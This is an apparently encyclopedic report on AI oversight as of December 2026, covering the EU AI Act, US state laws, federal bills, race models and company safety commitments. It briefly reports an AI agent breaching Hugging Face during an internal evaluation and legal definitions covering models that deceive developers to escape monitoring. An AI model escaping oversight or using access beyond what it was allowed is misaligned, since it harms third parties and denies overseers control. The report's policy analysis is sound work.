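# What happens when AI development has no binding oversight

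## What is binding AI oversight, and where is it missing?

AI oversight is the supervision of organizations that build and run artificial intelligence systems. It can consist of rules, inspections, tests, compulsory reports and sanctions, and can come from a government, a private auditor or the developer's own staff. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A frontier model can write software, probe computer networks for weaknesses and work through long tasks as an "agent", a program that acts with little human supervision. Advocates of oversight fear that such a model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a power grid, or that it could act against its developer's instructions.

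Laws governing these models are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed the first US statute on frontier safety in September 2025. The US Congress has passed no such law. Developers have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no authority can enforce as such. Most large developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI with President Trump, which was also voluntary according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

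### Five functions

Binding oversight is supervision based on a legal duty, with an outside body that can demand information, order a change or a halt, and punish a refusal. Statutes differ a good deal in how many of these elements they contain, so it helps to examine each function separately.

Binding oversight starts with a *legal duty*, because a company can't rewrite a statute itself, although it can lobby legislators to do so. It can rewrite its own safety framework between one model and the next, for good reasons or bad ones.

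*Access to information* means an outside body can obtain test results, incident records or the model itself without the developer's consent. A regulator without this access relies on the developer or a victim to disclose problems.

The *power to stop* covers orders to delay a release, withdraw a model from the market or halt its training. Legislators have been most reluctant to grant this power, since a wrong order can deprive a company of a product and its customers of a service. The argument for it is that some harms spread within days, and a fine imposed two years later comes too late to contain them.

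A *penalty* makes refusal expensive, so its size matters. California's law caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation and counts a developer as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million. At that threshold, the maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The last element is *remedy*, a way for injured people to obtain compensation or other relief. Because fines go to the treasury, a regime can bind a developer tightly and still leave victims to bear the loss. Conversely, some countries have no AI regulator, but their courts hear ordinary injury claims.

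These functions depend on one another. An authority that can stop a model but cannot see its test results has to guess when to stop it.

### Safety, accountability and reversibility

Missing oversight affects three outcomes. *Safety* is the degree to which AI systems avoid causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or action outside their authorized scope. *Accountability* means that an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Reversibility* is the ability to correct a mistake in time for the correction to matter, without unacceptable expense or disruption.

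A careful developer in a country without AI law may run a very safe model and be accountable to nobody for it. Reversibility depends partly on how a developer distributes its model. If the model runs only on servers the developer controls (a hosted model), the developer can switch it off. If the developer publishes the trained parameters for download (an open-weight model), neither it nor a court can recall the copies. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, since some harms are slow or costly to undo rather than permanent.

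### What the statutes require

The table compares seven regimes on the five functions as of December 2026. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Legislators use the number of operations as a rough measure of the model's power.

| Regime | Legal duty and start date | Information | Power to stop | Maximum penalty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with added duties from 10²⁵ operations | Documents, model access, incident reports "without undue delay" | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | National liability law |
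| US federal law | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary access | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | Ordinary injury law, mostly of the states |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, since 1 January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation | Ordinary injury law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar scope, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Ordinary injury law |
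| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar scope, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Incident reports and audits | None | Civil penalties | Ordinary injury law |
| China | Public generative AI services since 15 August 2023 | Security assessment, algorithm filing, inspection | Authorities can suspend a service | Fines under data and cybersecurity laws, up to 5% of turnover for personal-data violations | Complaints and civil claims |
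| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing agreements | None specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models | Ordinary injury law |

The EU has the fullest set of binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to keep the model off the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a provider that refuses. The act requires only that providers report incidents "without undue delay", but the code of practice that many providers have signed sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, with the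 shortest for disruption of critical infrastructure.

A separate part of the act covers "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay affects people such as job applicants rejected by software, but it does not change the Commission's powers over frontier models.

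The three US state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, are very similar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act has shorter deadlines and a higher fine for repeat violations. Illinois goes further on verification by requiring annual audits. *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, gives the audits'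 start date as 2028 and also lists a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

A statute's definition of an incident determines what developers must report to a regulator. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring can count without any injury, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So if a model breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer may not have to report it. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a federal draft of June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm. The draft also left out the clause on deception, so it was broader than the state laws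 on harm but narrower on deception.

China's interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can inspect training data and, unlike American regulators, suspend a service. But the assessment has concentrated on political content, illegal material and personal data, and only partly on the dangers that Western frontier laws address. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests frontier models with considerable expertise but needs developers' consent to do so.

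### Training, internal use and release

Even where a statute exists, it mostly applies once a product reaches the market. By then, the developer of a frontier model has trained it over weeks or months, tested it, and often used it for the company's own research and coding.

*Training* is almost entirely unsupervised. No regime in the table requires a developer to get permission before a large training run. The EU comes closest by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed, or will cross, the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission has no power to refuse the run, however, and the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

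*Internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model in its own work before or without public release, has slightly more oversight. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. Developers write both the assessments and the summaries themselves. In the EU, a model that a company uses only internally can fall outside the AI Act, and China's measures exempt research and services that never reach the Chinese public.

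The gap matters because a model can act on the outside world before anyone has bought it. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Within days, two members of Congress responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents within structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also requires that an operator have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year so, read literally, it would not cover a powerful new model in its first year on sale.

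The third stage is *approval before release*. Among the seven, only China requires it by law, for public services. American developers must publish documents when they release a model, but they don't need anyone's approval. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The executive branch has had more influence over releases than that text implies, but this influence does not come from a statute.

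### How the US federal gap arose

For eighteen months, Congress argued more about whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI developers than about what those developers should do. When federal law displaces state law, it is called preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. Supporters feared that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents in both parties objected that Congress was removing the only existing rules, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

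The White House then tried to act without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to put conditions on federal broadband money for states with such laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors from both parties objected, and Florida's Ron DeSantis argued that an executive order cannot block states. He had a point legally, since an order can direct agencies to sue and to withhold discretionary funds but cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The laws in California and New York survived the order, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funding may have discouraged states that had not yet acted.

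Each new state that regulates AI probably adds to compliance costs, but this concern about a patchwork of laws is weaker for frontier safety. The state frontier safety statutes share a model and many definitions, and they apply to only a few very large companies. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. The concern does support a single federal standard, but none has been adopted.

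Congress returned to the question in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have set federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft touched the work of as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would still have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A Senate draft in September also combined safety rules with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*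 (Stan, 2026). Its safety rules included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

On 19 November, Trahan released a revision of her bill that would displace only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force, which lawyers call a federal floor. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Preemption began as a way to prevent state rules for a decade, but by December 2026 the leading bills would preempt only state laws weaker than their own.

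### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, finds that the three leading proposals would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what would trigger a block.

| Bill | Sponsors and status | What government could block | When |
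|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D); discussion draft | Release of a model that appears unacceptably dangerous; fully automated AI research | Emergency halts almost at once after enactment; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D); introduced 3 December 2026 | Release of any covered model without a licence | Before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), with Obernolte (R) on the July version; under revision | Development, in the July version | On an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

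Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest into the uncovered stages. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and his co-authors read this as authority to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the only remedy Hashim and his co-authors describe in any of the three proposals. The sponsors also promise civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes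 the emergency authority as "targeted", for serious and immediate dangers.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime, under which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models. Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the government, which bears it under an emergency power, to the developer, which has to show that its model is acceptable. It also means that a slow regulator can hold up releases. A narrower House bill, the American AI Security Act, limits this delay by giving the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable once. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may deploy. This protects companies from an idle regulator, but it also means that models are approved by default when the agency has too few staff to review them in time.

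FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) used California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers would write their own plans, and licensed private bodies would check them. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, much more than under the state laws if a breach continues. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the commerce secretary's power under that version to suspend or restrict development. The secretary would have no federal standard to measure a model against, only the bill's definition of imminent danger, so a company would have good reason to contest an order in court.

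None of this is law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, as AP puts it, although the accord he signed in September left room for later regulation. The bills therefore need Republican support, but of the three, only the SAFE AI Act so far has a formal Republican sponsor in its current form. If Congress passed it and the president signed it on the first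 day of the new session, most of its provisions would take effect in July 2028.

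## Why might developers take less care when no rule binds them?

When a company's product can harm people who never bought it, the company bears only part of the risk it creates. Economists call this an externality, and the textbook example is a factory that saves money by polluting a river. A frontier developer may face a similar choice when it decides how long to test a model. Suppose another month of testing would cost it $100 million and prevent an expected $300 million of harm, of which $50 million would fall on the company itself. The extra month would leave society as a whole better off, but the company would lose $50 million by waiting, so even managers who aren't reckless might release the model early.

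Competition is a second reason developers might take less care. A developer that reaches the market first may take customers, investors and staff from its rivals, so one that delays a release by a month could lose more than that month's sales. Even a developer that would suffer badly in a disaster may accept more risk if it expects a rival to overtake it.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this second pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

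A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, for a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The rival does better by undercutting when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because that is the most care it can take without giving the rival a reason to overtake it.

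With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Both teams would prefer the leader to win at full safety, which would give the leader a payoff of 1 and the rival 0.5. But if the leader took full precautions, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. A closer race is more dangerous. With a lead of 0.05, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

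Armstrong and his co-authors did not include a regulator in their model, but its rules are simple enough to add one by hand. Every row below after the first does this, so only the first row is a result from the paper.

| Minimum safety level | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5, leader only | Rival | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
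| 0.8, leader only | Rival | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |
| 0.5, both teams | Leader | Just under 0.7 | About 30% |
| 0.8, both teams | Leader | Just under 1 | Close to 0, and never above 20% |

A minimum care level of 0.8 for both teams caps the risk at 20%, because neither can legally win with less. The leader would take more care than the minimum. Its rival can't drop below 0.8, so the leader can use its whole lead of 0.2 on extra precautions and still finish first.

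In the model, a minimum safety level that binds only the leader lets the rival win. A minimum of 0.8 is still better than no rule, because the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.6. A one-sided minimum of 0.5 is worse than no rule. People who argue that American rules would help Chinese developers fear roughly this outcome, and in the model their fear is justified when the rule is weak and the race is close. A leader that is 0.4 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.8 anyway, so a minimum at that level does not put it at a disadvantage.

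Nobody has measured capability or enmity on these scales, so the percentages aren't forecasts for any real company. The model does show that teams can end up with a risk they would all like to reduce, even though each has chosen sensibly given what the others do.

### More competitors, more information

To model many races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. With µ and enmity both at 1, their formulas give a 50% risk of disaster for two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and 67% for two teams that know everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

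More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are more likely to be close in capability. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

The paper reports the surprising result that a team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to cut safety that an uninformed team lacks. This is awkward for advocates of oversight, who generally want more disclosure, but the result depends on each team choosing its safety level once and never reacting to what the others do.

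*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

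Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a starker version with two players. A catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so its size cancels out when either compares leading with following. A larger catastrophe therefore does not delay the race, although it lowers the expected payoff from racing. The result assumes that the players are identical and that safety knowledge accumulates at a fixed rate regardless of what they spend. Tan acknowledges both limits, and the second is serious because developers choose how much safety research to fund.

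### Where regulation helps and where it backfires

These models suggest that a common rule could help everyone, including the companies it binds, but they don't imply that any rule is better than none. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when regulation improves the outcome. They simulated a population of developers that copy whichever strategy earns the most. An unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one and spends nothing on precautions, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

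When a large prize is close, two unsafe developers finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones but lose their earnings with probability *p*. Both do better by being safe if *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, which makes unsafe development more tempting. Safe conduct therefore spreads through the population only if *p* exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*v*).

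For developers who gain 50% in speed by ignoring safety, the thresholds for the risk to themselves are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger alone makes them careful, so a rule changes nothing. Between the two figures, they would all be better off acting safely but end up acting unsafely, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they are collectively better off taking the risk, so a safety rule lowers their welfare. When more than two teams compete, the middle range grows and the range in which developers are careful without a rule disappears.

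If the prize is far away, ordinary earnings matter more and safe strategies usually prevail. Han and his co-authors find that heavy monitoring can do harm in that case, because it discourages risks that would have been worth taking. A developer caught behaving unsafely loses its earnings for that round, which is a strong deterrent in a long race but matters little when a huge prize is near. The $1 million cap on penalties under California's law would matter similarly little to a company that expected to dominate the industry.

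The model's weak point is that it measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the basic version, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it, and an extension spreads the damage among the competitors. Neither version counts losses to bystanders. The model can therefore treat a 30% chance of disaster as acceptable for the sake of innovation, but few people outside the industry would accept that risk if the disaster could reach them. Including bystanders' losses would lower the threshold at which regulation helps.

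Rules can also backfire if they bind the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. If a minimum safety standard applies only to the specialist, the general-purpose developer has reason to spend less on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference.

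In the simplest version of the paper's model, suppose the two companies have equal costs, split the revenue equally, and each contribute one unit of safety without regulation, so the product reaches 2. The government now requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.8. The general developer can invest nothing and still receive its share of the revenue from a product at 1.8, so it makes more profit than before while the product becomes less safe. In the paper's simulations, suitable minimum standards for both companies avoided this and could leave both better off. This result supports regulating frontier developers directly, as the state laws do, in addition to regulating the uses of their AI models.

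A third question is whether a rule should limit speed or require more safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. The table gives Gan's results for a scenario in which unrestrained racing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

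| Scenario | Share of computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory slows to the common-rule level alone | 35% at its two rivals | 57% |
| All three must spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule limits capability research | 0.06% | 6% |

Mandatory safety work reduces the risk, but the laboratories offset part of that reduction by developing AI faster. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for controls and audits but doesn't mention speed. Turning the accord into law would not add a limit on speed. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to Gan's common rule because it includes a power to cap capability growth.

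There is good reason to be cautious about Gan's figures. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still helps but removes only 21 percentage points. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability, so the model isn't evidence that real laboratories race that hard. A share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, which looks attractive partly because Gan counts only the laboratories' eventual profits. He leaves out what the public would lose from a catastrophe and from waiting years longer for better medicine or cheaper services.

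### Do customers and reputation supply the missing pressure?

Customers will pay for safety in many products, such as cars with brakes that work, but these race models all treat it mainly as a cost. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that economists generally accept that markets reward product safety. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to protect its reputation.

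*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses an economic model of the AI supply chain to study how much companies invest in safety. Companies that build products on somebody else's language model compete partly on safety, and generally invest more in it than would maximize the industry's profits. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates for others. Market pressure to invest in safety is therefore weakest for frontier developers, where the most dangerous capabilities originate.

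Customers also reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank will notice if a chatbot insults its clients, and it can switch to another supplier. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against a model helping a stranger attack a power grid. Liability can make the developer pay for some of the harm from such an attack, if an injured person can prove the case and the company has the money.

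It is uncertain how strongly reputation affects AI developers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of mathematical models of social behaviour, lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research. A failure that stays secret doesn't damage a developer's reputation, and reputational damage comes too late if the first serious failure is catastrophic. The evidence that competition makes developers less careful isn't conclusive either. Companies have cited their competitors when weakening a safety pledge, as the race models would predict, but competition is also a convenient explanation for a decision made for other reasons.

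*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. In the experiment, 338 participants were paired and repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own chance of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

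The data did not support the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Unsafe choices were about as common at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their behaviour. In further analysis, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Being ahead seemed to make people more careful, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

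The results fit the idea that a rival's conduct affects people's choices more than the size of the danger does. But they come from an exploratory analysis, and every participant faced a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much safer their choices would have been without one. It also left out harm to others, since a participant's unsafe choices endangered only that participant.

### Can companies slow down together?

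In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of several competitors expressed support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether such restraint could last without a law. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

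Whether a firm takes less care depends on how the danger compares with the growth it would give up by slowing down. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the values in one of the paper's examples, a firm gives up 0.5 if both slow down and 1 if it slows down alone.

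If the danger of racing, expressed as a rate of disaster, is below 0.5, two firms won't keep holding back to the pace of safety research. Above 1, it no longer makes sense for both firms to race all the time, and mutual restraint can last without a government. Between 0.5 and 1, slowing down is worthwhile for each firm only if the other does too, so they might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. A binding rule would be especially useful in this range, because it could settle those expectations without forcing either firm to act against its interests. Even when the danger is high, a leader that is already far ahead of safety research may prefer to keep going.

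The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so the losses to society are an externality. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted those losses. A danger too small to slow two companies down could therefore still be far too large for the public.

Other papers also find that cooperation is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund that would use part of the race's profits to speed up safety research. But economists disagree about how much one company can achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down in response to a credible commitment.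 In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps if it loses. When the prize is relatively small, rivals may even speed up.

An agreement among rival companies to hold back can look like a cartel under competition law. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. A statute could remove that obstacle by requiring or permitting such coordination.

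Companies must also be able to see whether their rivals are keeping to an agreement. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until release, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a lasting lead before anyone reacted. At middle levels of danger, restraint failed altogether once the delay before rivals found out passed a certain length. Armstrong and his co-authors found instead that information increases the risk, but rivals in their model cannot respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to describe frontier developers better, since they release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, except perhaps in a final sprint where one lead would decide everything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay. California's reports on internal use only partly address the problem,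 because developers send them to the state, not to the competitors who would need the reassurance.

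## Do AI companies keep safety promises that nobody can enforce?

AI companies have made safety promises to governments since 2023, so there is now a record to check. In July of that year, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and publishing reports on their limitations. The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

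### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's score is its percentage of "yes" answers.

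The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on watermarking, which helps people recognize AI-generated sound and images. The average there was 92%, but half of the companies make no audio or image models and received credit without doing anything. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which was still higher than for any other commitment. The worst result was for the security of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the company scores it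 reports.)

Wang and colleagues answered "no" whenever they found no public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero may therefore still protect its models, and it may have good reason to keep the details private, since they can help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the average of 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, because people need to know about a reward before it can encourage them to report anything.

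The scoring was generous in other respects. Companies got credit for a constructive step even if they also undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore best read as the compliance an outsider could confirm, and actual compliance may be higher or lower.

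It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they already had a commercial reason to do that. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government's AI safety institute, and none of the 16 met the commitment to help citizens understand the technology.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

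At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

It is easy to check whether companies published their frameworks, which were due in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had missed at least part of the promise. Several companies, including xAI, published late. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the AI evaluation organization METR. Six had published nothing, and IBM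 and Samsung had published documents that only partly fit the description. Two of the six, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026.

A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On its 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%.

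Vague wording was a large part of the problem. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, so a company can keep developing without breaking its word. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and the companies' conduct may be better or worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework at all. At that time, only Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

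California's frontier AI law has made some of AI companies' safety promises enforceable, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. Anthropic has written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, and still describes its main safety policy as voluntary.

### Transparency and safety scores

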